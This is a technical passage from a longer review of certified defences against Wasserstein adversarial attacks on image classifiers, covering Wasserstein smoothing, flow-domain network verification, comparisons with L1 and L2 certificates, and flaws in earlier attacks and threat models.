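Levine and Feizi used the same network architectures that Wong and colleagues had attacked. For each noise level, they trained a separate base classifier on images with noise from the same distribution that the smoothed classifier would use. They used one noise draw per image in each epoch, and to save time, all the images in a batch of 128 shared the same draw.

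Smoothing depends heavily on this kind of training. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, measured its effect for Gaussian pixel noise with $\sigma=0.5$ on CIFAR-10. The correct label had a proven majority among the noisy copies for 63.4% of test pictures when the base classifier had trained on noisy pictures, but for only 8.4% when it had trained only on clean ones.

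Levine and Feizi certified each image with 10,000 votes at 95% confidence, so each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, whereas Cohen and colleagues allowed 0.1%. The radii below are for the $L_2$ ground distance, which the attack also uses.

### MNIST

Levine and Feizi compared adding noise to the flows with adding independent Laplace noise to every pixel. They converted the $L_1$ certificate from the pixel noise to a Wasserstein radius. "Base accuracy" is the share of noisy copies that the base classifier labels correctly, before voting.

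| $\sigma$ | Accuracy, flow noise | Accuracy, pixel noise | Base accuracy, flow noise | Base accuracy, pixel noise | Median certified radius, flow noise | Median certified radius, pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.71% | 98.87% | 97.94% | 97.47% | 0.0101 | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 97.98% | 97.44% | 94.95% | 89.32% | 0.0132 | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 93.99% | 91.11% | 79.72% | 67.08% | 0.0095 | 0.0030 |
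| 0.05 | 74.22% | 61.44% | 43.67% | 33.80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 49.41% | 34.92% | 30.26% | 25.56% | 0 | none |

The best median certified radius is 0.0132, at $\sigma=0.01$, where accuracy is about one percentage point below the undefended network's 98.9%. With pixel noise, the best median certified radius is 0.0062.

In a digit of average total mass, a radius of 0.0132 lets an attacker move the intensity of 1.35 white pixels by one step. If the attacker moves intensity only along rows and columns, the limit is 1.9 white pixels, because the underlying proof measures distance in grid steps. These amounts are small compared with everyday changes. Shifting the whole digit by one pixel requires 76 times the certified radius, and the three-pixel blur that Hu and colleagues measured requires about 23 times.

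A certificate always has a positive radius, so the zeros in the last rows apparently mean that the vote picked the right label for at least half of the digits, but the digit at the median had no proven majority. At $\sigma=0.05$ the base classifier is right on only 43.67% of noisy copies, yet the vote is right on 74.22% of digits, because a label can win with well under half of the votes if the rest are scattered among other labels.

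Levine and Feizi's practical formula certifies nothing for such wins, because it uses only the top label's probability. If that probability were 45% at $\sigma=0.05$ and no other label had more than 10%, comparing the two directly would give a radius of $\frac{0.05}{4}\ln 4.5 = 0.019$, which is larger than the best median in the table. This example is hypothetical, since Levine and Feizi did not publish the runner-up's votes, but it suggests they may have underrated the higher noise levels.

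### Why noise on the flows does less damage

The conversion from pixel noise loses a factor of $\sqrt2$ in the radius. The measured gap is larger and grows with the noise, from a factor of 1.6 at $\sigma=0.005$ to 2.5 at 0.01 and 3.2 at 0.02. The rest of the gap must come from the votes. The published medians at $\sigma=0.01$ imply that the digit at the median had a top-label probability of at least 99.5% with flow noise and 95.2% with pixel noise.

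Levine and Feizi explain the difference by considering the total intensity of a region, which a classifier might use to detect whether part of a digit occupies it. For a square of $k$ by $k$ pixels, flow noise adds a variance of $4k\sigma^2$ to this total, as given earlier, and pixel noise adds $k^2\sigma^2$, so flow noise disturbs the total less only when $k>4$.

The gain is bigger for regions at the edge of the picture, because no intensity crosses that edge. A corner square of 14 by 14 pixels, a quarter of an MNIST picture, has 28 pairs of pixels across its inner border. At $\sigma=0.01$, the noise in the square's total intensity has a standard deviation of 0.053 with flow noise and 0.14 with pixel noise. A quarter holds 0.25 of the intensity on average, so the standard deviation is about a fifth of the average signal with flow noise and more than half of it with pixel noise.

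The same reasoning covers any weighted sum of pixels. With weights $w_i$, the variance of the sum is

$$\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2 \ \text{ for pixel noise,} \qquad \sigma^2\!\!\sum_{i,j\ \text{adjacent}}\!\! (w_i-w_j)^2 \ \text{ for flow noise,}$$

where the second sum counts each adjacent pair once. Flow noise barely disturbs a sum whose weights vary smoothly across the picture. For a checkerboard of weights $+1$ and $-1$, its variance is about eight times that of pixel noise. A Wasserstein attacker has the same strengths and weaknesses, so the defender's noise is strongest in the directions where the attacker is strongest, and the classifier can rely on broad features that neither can change much.

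This explanation fits the table, but Levine and Feizi offer it only as a plausible intuition, and they did not test which features their networks use. The features that benefit must be fairly large. The MNIST network begins with filters that cover 4 by 4 pixels, the size at which a plain sum gains nothing, so the advantage probably arises in later layers that combine many filters. A pen stroke three pixels wide and ten long hardly benefits either, because its border has 26 pairs of pixels and its interior has 30 pixels.

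### The ceiling set by 10,000 votes

At the smallest noise level, the median radius depends on the number of votes rather than on the classifier. Even 10,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of at most $2.03\sigma$, because they only raise the lower bound on the top label's probability to $0.05^{1/10{,}000}$, or 0.9997. On MNIST, the smallest noise level is $\sigma=0.005$, which gives a ceiling of 0.0101, equal to the median that Levine and Feizi report. On CIFAR-10, the smallest noise level is $\sigma=0.00005$, and the ceiling of 0.000101 also equals the reported median. They do not mention this ceiling, which is calculated here from their formula and sample size.

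A single dissenting vote would lower the radius to $1.91\sigma$, or 0.0096 on MNIST, so the match means that for at least half of the test pictures, the base classifier gave the right label to all 10,000 noisy copies. The true radius of those pictures may be much larger, but certifying a larger radius would take more votes. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the median at $\sigma=0.005$ would be 0.0130, about the same as the best published value but with higher accuracy. The lenient 95% confidence level matters less, since raising it to 99.9% would lower the ceiling only to $1.82\sigma$.

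Using the tighter Laplace bound helps more than adding votes. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) lists this bound among the standard guarantees. Both the old and new formulas increase with $p$, so the same image remains the median and we can convert the published medians directly. The best median rises from 0.0132 to 0.0230 on MNIST and from 0.000223 to 0.00038 on CIFAR-10.

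### CIFAR-10

The noise levels on CIFAR-10 are about a hundred times smaller than on MNIST, because each pixel of a photograph holds a much smaller share of the total intensity.

| $\sigma$ | Accuracy | Abstentions | Base accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 87.01% | 0.24% | 86.02% | 0.000101 |
| 0.0001 | 83.39% | 0.42% | 82.08% | 0.000179 |
| 0.0002 | 77.57% | 0.66% | 75.46% | 0.000223 |
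| 0.0005 | 68.75% | 1.01% | 65.12% | 0.000209 |
| 0.001 | 61.65% | 1.77% | 57.03% | 0.000127 |

At the best median radius, 0.000223, an attacker can move about a third of one full colour value by one pixel, for example by taking 83 levels of red, on a scale from 0 to 255, from one pixel and adding them to its neighbour, with no other change to the image. Shifting the whole image by one pixel would require a radius about 4,500 times as large. With this defence, accuracy falls about 17 points from the undefended ResNet18's 94.7% on clean images.

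The best CIFAR-10 radius is 59 times smaller than the best MNIST radius. Differences in total image mass account for a factor of 14. The remaining factor of four is a real difference in how much light the certificates allow to move, 1.35 white pixels on MNIST and 0.32 of a colour value on CIFAR-10.

At $\sigma=0.0002$, the noise is heavy, with a standard deviation of 0.58 on the scale from 0 to 1 for each colour value away from the edges. The classifier still gets 77.57% of pictures right. Lin and colleagues tested slightly weaker Gaussian pixel noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and their classifier got 63.4% right. The networks and the scoring differ, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with the argument about large regions. Levine and Feizi did not run their pixel-noise baseline on CIFAR-10.

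### Under attack

Levine and Feizi also ran the attack of Wong and colleagues on their smoothed classifiers. A vote count gives an attacker no gradient to follow, because a tiny change to the picture usually changes no votes. The attack therefore used the gradient of a softer classifier, which averages the base classifier's label probabilities over 128 noisy copies. After each round, they checked the altered picture with the actual vote over 10,000 noisy copies. When the attack failed on a digit in all 200 rounds, that digit took about two million runs of the network. On CIFAR-10, they attacked a random sample of 1,000 pictures instead of the full test set.

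They published the results as curves:

- On MNIST, the smoothed classifier with $\sigma=0.01$ did better than the undefended network. It also beat the rounding defence and the network certified for $L_\infty$ changes at every attack size.
- Against small attacks on MNIST it did better than adversarial training too, but against large ones adversarial training won.
- On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier with $\sigma=0.0002$ did much better than the undefended network and worse than the adversarially trained one.

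Higher clean accuracy probably explains part of the lead at small radii. On MNIST, the smoothed classifier has a clean accuracy of 97.98%, compared with 97.3% for the released adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network has the higher clean accuracy, at 80.7% compared with 77.57%. Levine and Feizi suggest combining the two defences by training the base classifier on adversarial examples made for the smoothed one. This would take a lot of computation because both the attack and the smoothing are slow.

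*Wasserstein Smoothing* describes its curves as a lower bound on accuracy under attack. This is because the vote is random and the attack counts as successful the first time the vote is wrong or the classifier abstains, so an image near the decision boundary has up to 200 chances to fail by bad luck. The bound applies only to this particular attack, and a stronger one could push accuracy well below the curves.

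On MNIST, the median radius at which the attack succeeded was around 1, two orders of magnitude above the median certified radius. Some of the gap arises because the attack tends to move the image much less than its nominal radius allows. The rest could come from loose certificates or from the attack missing adversarial examples that exist. These experiments can't separate the two, because the attack was only tested at radii larger than any certificate. With $\sigma=0.01$, no digit can have a certificate beyond 0.0203, while the attack starts at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the certificates end at 0.0004 and the attack starts at 0.001. Every accuracy measured under attack is therefore at an uncertified radius, where the true robust accuracy could be anything from zero up to the measured value.

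### Ordinary certificates have caught up

The 2019 evaluation compared Wasserstein smoothing with a weak baseline, Laplace noise added to the pixels. Certificates against $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks have improved greatly since, and the conversion rule turns any of them into a Wasserstein certificate. On CIFAR-10, the best converted certificates now cover a larger Wasserstein radius than Wasserstein smoothing does.

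The strongest evidence comes from Levine and Feizi's *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021), which replaced added noise with random thresholds. For each pixel, the defender draws a threshold uniformly between 0 and $2\lambda$. A threshold between 0 and 1 splits that range in two, and the pixel takes the midpoint of the part that contains its value. If the threshold is above 1, the pixel becomes 0.5 regardless of its original value.

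An attacker who changes a pixel by $\delta_i$ affects the noisy copy only if the threshold lies between the old value and the new one, and this happens with probability $|\delta_i|/(2\lambda)$. Summing over all pixels shows that the noisy copies of the original and attacked images differ with probability at most $\|\delta\|_1/(2\lambda)$, and no label's probability can change by more than that. The label is therefore safe up to an $L_1$ radius of $\lambda(p_A-p_B)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the top label and the runner-up.

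The thresholds of different pixels need not be independent, so one random number can set them all. Stored pictures have only 256 brightness levels, which leaves a few thousand distinct cases, and the defender can run them all. The probabilities are then exact, with no confidence level and no ceiling from sampling. At the highest noise level this took 0.41 seconds per picture, compared with 13.44 seconds for 100,000 random votes.

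The table converts this certificate and several $L_2$ certificates, using the average total mass of 1,454. The last column is calculated, except in the first row.

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Certificate | Share certified | Wasserstein radius covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein smoothing, 2019 | 77.6% | Wasserstein | 50% | 0.00022 |
| Random thresholds, 2021 | 68.0% | $L_1$ 2.0 | 51.3% | 0.00069 |
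| Random thresholds with less noise, 2021 | 77.9% | $L_1$ 1.0 | 63.1% | 0.00034 |
| Three smoothed networks combined, 2023 | 76.4% | $L_2$ 0.75 | 51.4% | 0.00036 |
| BRONet-L, 2025 | 81.6% | $L_2$ 72/255 | 57.2% | 0.00014 |
| SLL with generated training pictures | 85.6% | $L_2$ 108/255 | 53.3% | 0.00021 |

The random thresholds certify about three times the radius of Wasserstein smoothing for half of the pictures. At equal clean accuracy, they also certify a larger radius for 63% of pictures instead of 50%. The result does not depend on using an average mass, since even a completely white picture, with the largest possible mass of 3,072, would get a Wasserstein radius of 0.00033 from an $L_1$ certificate of 2.0. The tighter Laplace formula raises the radius for Wasserstein smoothing to 0.00038, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

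The figure for three combined networks comes from *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023), which used Gaussian noise and tested on 500 pictures. BRONet-L and SLL are Lipschitz networks, a different family. Their design limits how fast any label's score can change as the picture changes, so a single run gives an exact certificate that the top label is safe until the attacker has moved far enough to close its lead. The BRONet-L results are in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), and the SLL results are in *LipNeXt* (2026), which compares networks trained with extra pictures from an image generator. After conversion, SLL's radius almost equals that of Wasserstein smoothing, and its clean accuracy is eight points higher. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*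 (October 2026) still named randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading methods against $L_2$ attacks.

#### Two higher claims

Lin and colleagues report far better numbers, certifying 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images at an $L_1$ radius of 3.0 and 75.2% at an $L_2$ radius of 1.0. The $L_1$ radius would convert to a Wasserstein radius of 0.0010. But they approximate the network's response to noise with a linear extrapolation from the clean image, instead of running the network on noisy images, and then draw their votes from a distribution fitted to that approximation. Their error analysis covers the fitting step but not the extrapolation.

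The baseline results show how inaccurate the approximation can be. When real votes were counted, a network trained without noise had a proven majority for the right label on only 8.4% of pictures at $\sigma=0.5$. The approximation gives 85.4% for networks trained in the same way. The two numbers can't both be true of the same smoothed classifier, so these results are estimates and don't belong in a table of certificates.

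Hong and colleagues vary the noise from pixel to pixel, and Lin and colleagues list this method at 74.0% for an $L_2$ radius of 1.0. Its strongest variant uses a small network to compute the noise's strength and average from the clean picture, and the proof assumes that both stay fixed when the attacker changes the picture. A deployed classifier receives only the altered picture, so it can't recompute the original noise. In principle, a noise generator given the clean picture could also add a pattern that reveals the label. Hong and colleagues also describe variants that avoid the problem by using one noise pattern for all pictures.

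#### What the comparison says about flow noise

The newer methods do better because of better noise and exact counting, not because they work on pixels. Some of the same improvements, such as uniform noise, might also help flow noise. On pixels, uniform noise alone was enough to beat Wasserstein smoothing. When Levine and Feizi reran the method of Yang and colleagues, it certified 50.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures at an $L_1$ radius of 1.5, which converts to a Wasserstein radius of 0.00052.

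Random thresholds don't transfer so easily, because many flow plans lead to the same picture. The choice of plan makes no difference with additive noise, but rounding a plan to the midpoint of an interval gives different results for different plans, so the smoothed answer would no longer depend on the picture alone. The defender could fix one plan for each picture, but the plans of two nearby pictures might then be far apart, and the proof would fail.

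It is also unclear how much flow noise helps on photographs. Lin and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 result for pixel noise that uses Laplace noise and the same older formula as Wasserstein smoothing. It certifies 55.7% of pictures at an $L_1$ radius of 0.5 and 33.2% at 1.0, so after conversion its median certified radius lies between 0.00017 and 0.00034, a range that includes Wasserstein smoothing's median of 0.000223. The networks differ, but the clear advantage of flow noise on MNIST does not appear here.

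To match Wasserstein smoothing on MNIST, an $L_1$ certificate would need a median radius of about 2.7, or an $L_2$ certificate about 1.9. On CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ certificates still guarantee a much smaller Wasserstein radius than Wasserstein smoothing does. The best networks in the 2025 comparison certify 35.3% of images at an $L_\infty$ radius of 8/255, but even that covers a Wasserstein radius of only 0.00002.

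### Heartbeats

The 2023 paper *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* tried Wasserstein smoothing on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Networks sort these recordings into classes such as a normal heartbeat and a heart attack. The paper's attack moves parts of the signal forwards or backwards in time. On three datasets, it made the networks misclassify up to 62%, 74% and 100% of recordings.

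In the certification test with $\sigma=0.01$, up to 100% of recordings were certified at radii below 0.01, and the share fell at larger radii. The 100% figure is hard to accept as a share of all recordings, because the undefended networks mislabel between 0.7% and 17% of them, and a certificate on a wrong label shouldn't count. It may cover only recordings that the network already labelled correctly.

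A second test used $\sigma=0.1$ and only recordings on which the attack had already succeeded, so the undefended accuracy was zero. Smoothing recovered some of the correct labels when the attack was small. Beyond a Wasserstein distance of about 0.06, the gain levelled off at a low value, although the altered heartbeats still looked almost the same as the originals. When the attacker could change individual values by up to 0.2 instead of 0.1, smoothing helped very little at any distance.

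Flow plans are unique for a single row, so the random-threshold method might work on recordings like these after all. Few researchers seem to have developed certificates against Wasserstein attacks since 2019. Wegel and colleagues developed one in 2021 that keeps the flow domain but drops the noise, so it applies to the original network.

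## Verifying an ordinary network in the flow domain

Wasserstein smoothing certifies a voting procedure, and the underlying network may remain fragile. Wegel and colleagues certify the network itself. They use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network gives every input in a set the same label. Verifiers for $L_1$ balls already existed in 2021, and the Wasserstein distance is an $L_1$ distance between flow plans, so Wegel and colleagues only had to build a network that takes flow plans as input.

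Apart from rounding errors, such a certificate holds with certainty instead of at 95% confidence. The deployed classifier also runs once per image instead of 10,000 times.

### Merging the flows into the first layer

Applying a flow plan to a picture takes only additions and subtractions, so the function $\Delta$ has a simple matrix form:

$$\Delta(u,\delta) = u + A\delta .$$

Here $u$ is the reference picture. The matrix $A$ has one row per pixel and one column per pair of adjacent pixels, so it is 784 by 1,512 for MNIST. Each column has a $-1$ for the pixel that sends intensity, a $+1$ for the pixel that receives it, and zeros elsewhere.

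Most image classifiers begin by computing $Vx+c$, where $V$ is a matrix of weights and $c$ a list of constants. Substituting the flow form of the picture gives

$$V(u+A\delta)+c = (VA)\,\delta + (Vu+c),$$

which is a layer of the same type with new weights and new constants. The later layers stay as they are. The merged network gives each flow plan the label that the original network gives the corresponding picture, and this works for convolutional and recurrent networks as well as for fully connected ones.

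To certify a picture $x$, the defender finds a plan $\delta_x$ that turns $u$ into $x$ and runs an $L_1$ verifier on the merged network around $\delta_x$. By the flow lemma, every picture within Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of $x$ has a plan within $L_1$ distance $\rho$ of $\delta_x$. Any $L_1$ radius the verifier proves is therefore also a Wasserstein radius under the $L_1$ ground distance for the original network.

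### Bounds from adjacent weights

Pixel intervals fail for Wasserstein balls because they allow every pixel to reach its extreme at once. In the flow domain, the verifier can instead start by bounding the first layer's outputs directly.

Take one unit of the first layer, with a weight $v_i$ for each pixel $i$. If an amount $\eta$ moves from pixel $i$ to its neighbour $j$, the unit's output changes by $(v_j-v_i)\,\eta$. An attacker with a total budget of $\rho$ does best by spending all of it on the pair of pixels with the largest difference, which gives the same limit on weighted sums as the dual formula:

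$$\rho \max_{i,j\ \text{adjacent}} |v_i - v_j| .$$

This is a special case of a rule that *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) states for all $L_p$ balls. Over an $L_1$ ball, a linear function can change by at most the radius times its largest coefficient. Here, the coefficients are the differences between adjacent weights.

A small example, not taken from Wegel and colleagues, has a row of three pixels, a unit with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, and a radius of 0.1. Neighbouring weights differ by 0.3 and 0.1, so the output can change by at most $0.1\times0.3=0.03$. If intervals are used instead, each pixel can rise or fall by 0.1, and the bound is $0.1\times(0.2+0.5+0.4)=0.11$. Reaching that bound would require all three pixels to brighten by 0.1, raising the total intensity from 1 to 1.3.

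The gap between the interval bound and the flow bound grows with the number of pixels, because the interval bound adds a term for each one. Suppose a unit takes all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit as input and its weights are all either 0.05 or $-0.05$. Intervals of $\pm\rho$ around each pixel allow the output to change by $39.2\rho$, while the flow bound is at most $0.1\rho$.

The same formula is useful in later layers. FROWN, the verifier that Wegel and colleagues used, relies on linear bound propagation. It bounds each nonlinear unit above and below by straight lines, so that linear functions of the input bound every later unit and finally the top label's lead over a rival. Over the flow ball, the minimum of the linear lower bound on that lead is its value at the centre minus $\rho$ times its largest coefficient in absolute value.

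### Flows that no attacker can use

Many plans in the $L_1$ ball of flows produce impossible images because they take more intensity from a pixel than it has. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, and any net flow out of a black pixel makes its intensity negative. Wegel and colleagues point out that a random plan on MNIST has almost no chance of avoiding this.

They call a plan feasible if it produces no negative pixels:

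$$u + A\delta \ge 0 ,$$

with one inequality per pixel. These inequalities cut flat slices off the $L_1$ ball and leave a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. A verifier that accepts convex polytopes can then ignore the impossible pictures.

Suppose the three-pixel row is $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$, so the unit outputs 0.45, and the label changes once the output exceeds 0.46. The smallest plan in the full $L_1$ ball that changes the label moves 0.033 from pixel 1 to pixel 2, but pixel 1 is black and would become negative. A real attacker has to move 0.1 from pixel 3 to pixel 2. Excluding infeasible plans therefore triples the certified radius, from 0.033 to 0.1. If the label changed when the output fell, excluding them would not increase the radius, because pixel 2 has intensity that can be moved to pixel 1.

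Wegel and colleagues measured the effect on a linear classifier, for which both radii can be computed exactly. Without the inequalities, the radius is the top label's lead over a rival label divided by the largest difference between adjacent weights that produce that lead, using whichever rival gives the smallest result. With the inequalities, finding the radius requires solving a linear program. In their example, adding the inequalities made the radius about 1.6 times as large.

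#### When the certificate is exact

A complete verifier determines whether an adversarial example exists in the set it receives. If that set is the polytope of feasible flows, the certified radius is exactly the distance $\varepsilon$ to the nearest adversarial example. Every feasible plan closer than $\varepsilon$ to $\delta_x$ produces an image with the right label, so a complete verifier can prove every radius below $\varepsilon$. It can't prove a radius above $\varepsilon$, because by the flow lemma some plan at distance $\varepsilon$ produces the adversarial example.

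Both conditions are necessary. An incomplete verifier may fail to prove a true claim. A complete verifier that searches the full $L_1$ ball may find a plan that changes the label only by making pixels negative, which would make the radius too small. Different plans that produce the same image do not affect the result, because the merged network gives them all the same label.

The exactness holds for the $L_1$ ground distance but is lost when converting to $L_2$. Wegel and colleagues also set no upper limit on pixel brightness, so an allowed image may contain a pixel brighter than white. Adding one inequality per pixel would exclude those images.

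### Does the reference picture matter?

Wegel and colleagues suspected that the choice of reference $u$ might affect the results of an incomplete verifier. They certified 100 MNIST digits on a three-layer fully connected network, using six references: two random-noise images, two images with all the intensity on one randomly chosen pixel, and two MNIST digits. The mean and spread of the radii were nearly the same for all six, but the radius of an individual digit often differed a lot between references. Taking the largest of the six radii for each digit improved the results substantially.

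Their own formulas make this result puzzling. If an attacker adds a plan $\eta$ to $\delta_x$, the picture becomes

$$u + A(\delta_x+\eta) = x + A\eta ,$$

and $u$ has dropped out. The outputs of the merged first layer are the same for every reference, and so are the feasibility inequalities. The differences must therefore have another cause, such as a numerical search that stops in different places, rounding errors or a mistake in the code. If every run ended with a valid but imperfect bound, keeping the largest is safe, and repeated runs with one reference might have worked as well. If errors caused the differences, keeping the largest selects the worst errors.

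Choosing $x$ itself as the reference would be simplest, because the defender then doesn't have to solve a transport problem to find $\delta_x$.

### Four times the radius of smoothing

Wegel and colleagues report that their certificates were around four times as large as those of Wasserstein smoothing. They compared their three-layer network with a smoothed classifier whose base classifier was about equally accurate, at around 98% on MNIST.

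The two sets of radii may not be directly comparable. Wegel and colleagues measure theirs with the $L_1$ ground distance, whereas Levine and Feizi divided theirs by $\sqrt2$ for the $L_2$ distance before publishing them. Wegel and colleagues don't say whether they undid this division. If they didn't, the true factor is about 2.8.

The smoothed classifier was also at a disadvantage. The description fits the noise level $\sigma=0.005$, where the base classifier labels 97.94% of noisy copies correctly. At that level, the median radius is the largest that 10,000 votes can certify, so it is a poor measure of the smoothed classifier's robustness. The tighter Laplace bound raises the median by 83% with the same votes. The table shows how the factor changes, assuming that Wegel and colleagues compared their radii with the published median.

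| Smoothing certificate | Median radius, $L_1$ ground distance | Factor if the published radius was not converted | Factor if it was converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.0143 | 2.8 | 4 |
| With the tighter Laplace bound | 0.0262 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

More votes could narrow the gap further. Part of the factor may also come from taking the largest radius over several references, because the comparison used "fine-tuned" certificates, and Wegel and colleagues use that term for both this step and the feasibility inequalities.

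Even so, an ordinary network without noise did at least as well as smoothing. Under the same assumption, a factor of four gives a radius between 0.040 and 0.057. An attacker limited to that radius can move the intensity of four to six white pixels by one step in a digit of average mass. Shifting the whole digit by one pixel still requires a radius 18 to 25 times as large.

#### Why depth is a problem

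Wegel and colleagues don't claim that their certificates are better in general, because programs like FROWN scale very badly with depth. They scale badly because they replace the ReLU units with straight lines. If a unit's input lies between $-a$ and $a$, the upper line runs from 0 at the left end to $a$ at the right end. At an input of zero, the line is at $a/2$ although the true output is 0. This gap widens the range computed for the next layer's inputs, so more units there have ranges that include zero, and their lines are further from the true outputs. After enough layers, the lower bound on the top label's lead is negative even when no adversarial example exists.

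Complete verifiers avoid the slack by splitting the problem into cases, such as a unit's input being positive or negative. The number of cases can double with each unit that needs splitting. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the computational complexity of the complete verifier MIPVerify is exponential in the number of such units. Smoothing avoids this problem because its guarantee depends only on the votes.

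### What newer verifiers could add

Verifiers have improved a great deal since FROWN appeared in 2019. Singh, Kumar and colleagues found a better way to handle $L_1$ balls in *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs* (2021), published the same year as the flow-domain paper. Every point in such a ball is a weighted average of the ball's centre and corners. The ReLU function is convex, so its output at any point is at most the same weighted average of its outputs at the centre and corners. This gives the tightest possible linear upper bound for a single first-layer unit, and they extended the idea to later layers. On the same networks and with the same computing budget, they proved $L_1$ robustness for 13.6% more test images than earlier methods on MNIST, and for up to 14.4% more on CIFAR-10.

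The method should work for flows unchanged, because it allows any affine map between the corners and the first layer. Each corner of the flow ball corresponds to the image produced when the attacker uses the whole budget to move mass between one pair of adjacent pixels. For an MNIST digit, the ball has 3,024 corners, two for each pair (one in each direction).

#### Polytopes instead of boxes

Exact certificates need a complete verifier that accepts the feasibility inequalities. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes the seven tools that finished that year's contest. At least two, PyRAT and nnenum, are complete for ReLU networks, given enough time. The benchmarks included image classifiers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which are much harder than MNIST. Two tools, nnenum and NNV, represent inputs as star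 sets. A star set consists of a centre plus combinations of fixed directions, with coefficients that satisfy linear inequalities. The images $x+A\eta$, where $\eta$ is a feasible flow, form exactly such a set.

Most tools, however, specialise in boxes, in which each input has its own interval. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) still tests verifiers on $L_\infty$ boxes. In *Fit-LRP*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) show how much a box can loosen a bound. For a spacecraft docking problem, they wanted to prove that a function stays negative over a region with slanted sides. Their final linear bound gave $+23.1$ over the enclosing box, which proves nothing, but $-0.82$ over the region itself, which completes the proof. Their problems have only a few input variables, while a flow polytope for MNIST has 1,512.

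*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes how α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 contest, can combine a box with linear inequalities. For a single inequality, the method computes the exact bound by a quick search over one number. When there are several, it handles them one at a time, which gives a valid bound but not always the best one. In the paper's test, the method took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for a standard linear programming solver, with similar accuracy.

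A flow polytope fits this format. Splitting each signed flow into two non-negative amounts, one per direction, gives 3,024 variables between 0 and $\rho$. One inequality limits their sum to $\rho$, and 784 more keep the pixels from becoming negative. With only the first inequality, the exact bound of Zhou and colleagues reduces to the adjacent-weight bound, because it is optimal to put all of the flow on one pair of adjacent pixels.

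Verifiers for few-pixel attacks already use a similar combination. An attacker who may change any $t$ pixels can push each to its limit, so the enclosing box contains every possible picture, just as it does for a Wasserstein ball. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, proved that the smallest convex set containing these attacks is the intersection of that box and a stretched $L_1$ ball. Computing bounds over this set made a complete verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks, which included MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

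Nobody appears to have run any of these newer tools in the flow domain. Complete verification of large networks would probably still be too slow, and *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) describes complete verification as generally too computationally demanding to use in practice. A small MNIST network is a more realistic target, especially since few units need splitting at small radii. Computing its exact radii would also help explain the hundredfold gap between certified radii and the radii at which attacks succeed, by showing how much of the gap for that network comes from loose proofs and how much from weak attacks.

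## Stronger attacks and a corrected threat model

The gap between certified radii and the radii at which attacks succeeded was partly due to weak attacks. Two papers from 2020 introduced much stronger ones. Hu and colleagues also corrected the threat model, which had allowed an attacker to dim an image without increasing the measured Wasserstein distance. Wu and colleagues replaced the approximate projection in the 2019 attack with an exact one.

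### Dimming a picture for free

The 2019 definition normalises images before comparing them, so it ignores their total mass. Hu and colleagues used this to break Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network without any search, by dividing every pixel value by 30. The dimmed digits are at Wasserstein distance zero from the originals, but the network mislabelled 86% of them.

At a thirtieth of its brightness, a white pixel has a value of 8.5 on the scale from 0 to 255, so the digit is almost invisible on a screen. This is a poor example of a subtle attack, but it shows a flaw in the definition. If the ball of radius zero contains pictures that fool the network 86% of the time, robust accuracy is at most 14% at every radius. The 2019 attack never exploited this flaw because it rescales each projected picture to the original total mass.

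A classifier that normalises its own input is not vulnerable to dimming. Levine and Feizi's theorem assumes a normalised image. If the defender divides each picture by its total mass, adds the noise and passes the result directly to the network, a digit and its dimmed copy give it identical inputs. But a developer might multiply the noisy picture by its original mass, since networks usually expect values from 0 to 1. The network would then receive the dimmed digit, and the certificate would cover only pictures with the same total mass.

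Storing the dimmed digit in whole brightness levels also introduces a rounding error of up to half a level in each grey pixel, which grows to up to 15 levels when normalising restores the brightness. In a digit with about 90 grey pixels, average rounding errors would be enough to reach the median certified radius on MNIST.

Dividing a colour image by the sum over all three channels cancels uniform dimming but not a change of tint. The smoothing certificate doesn't cover tint changes.

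### What clipping does to the distance

The other flaw is in the attack algorithm. The 2019 projection doesn't keep pixel values at or below 1, the maximum in a valid image, so the attack clips larger values to 1 afterwards. Clipping is harmless in $L_p$ attacks because it only moves a pixel closer to its original value, but in a Wasserstein attack it reduces the image's total intensity.

Wu and colleagues point out that when clipping changes a picture's total mass, its distance to the original is undefined, because no transport plan connects two pictures with different total masses. Normalising the clipped picture makes the distance defined again but can increase it by spreading the lost intensity over the whole picture. If clipping removes 5% of a digit's intensity and normalising returns it to strokes six pixels away on average, this could add about 0.3 to the distance.

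The clipping flaw had little effect in 2019. Hu and colleagues found that the original attack often uses less than half of its budget, so clipped images rarely exceed it. When they made the attack strong enough to use the full budget, clipping pushed images over it by 50% on average, and some by more than 200%.

Their corrected ball closes both holes:

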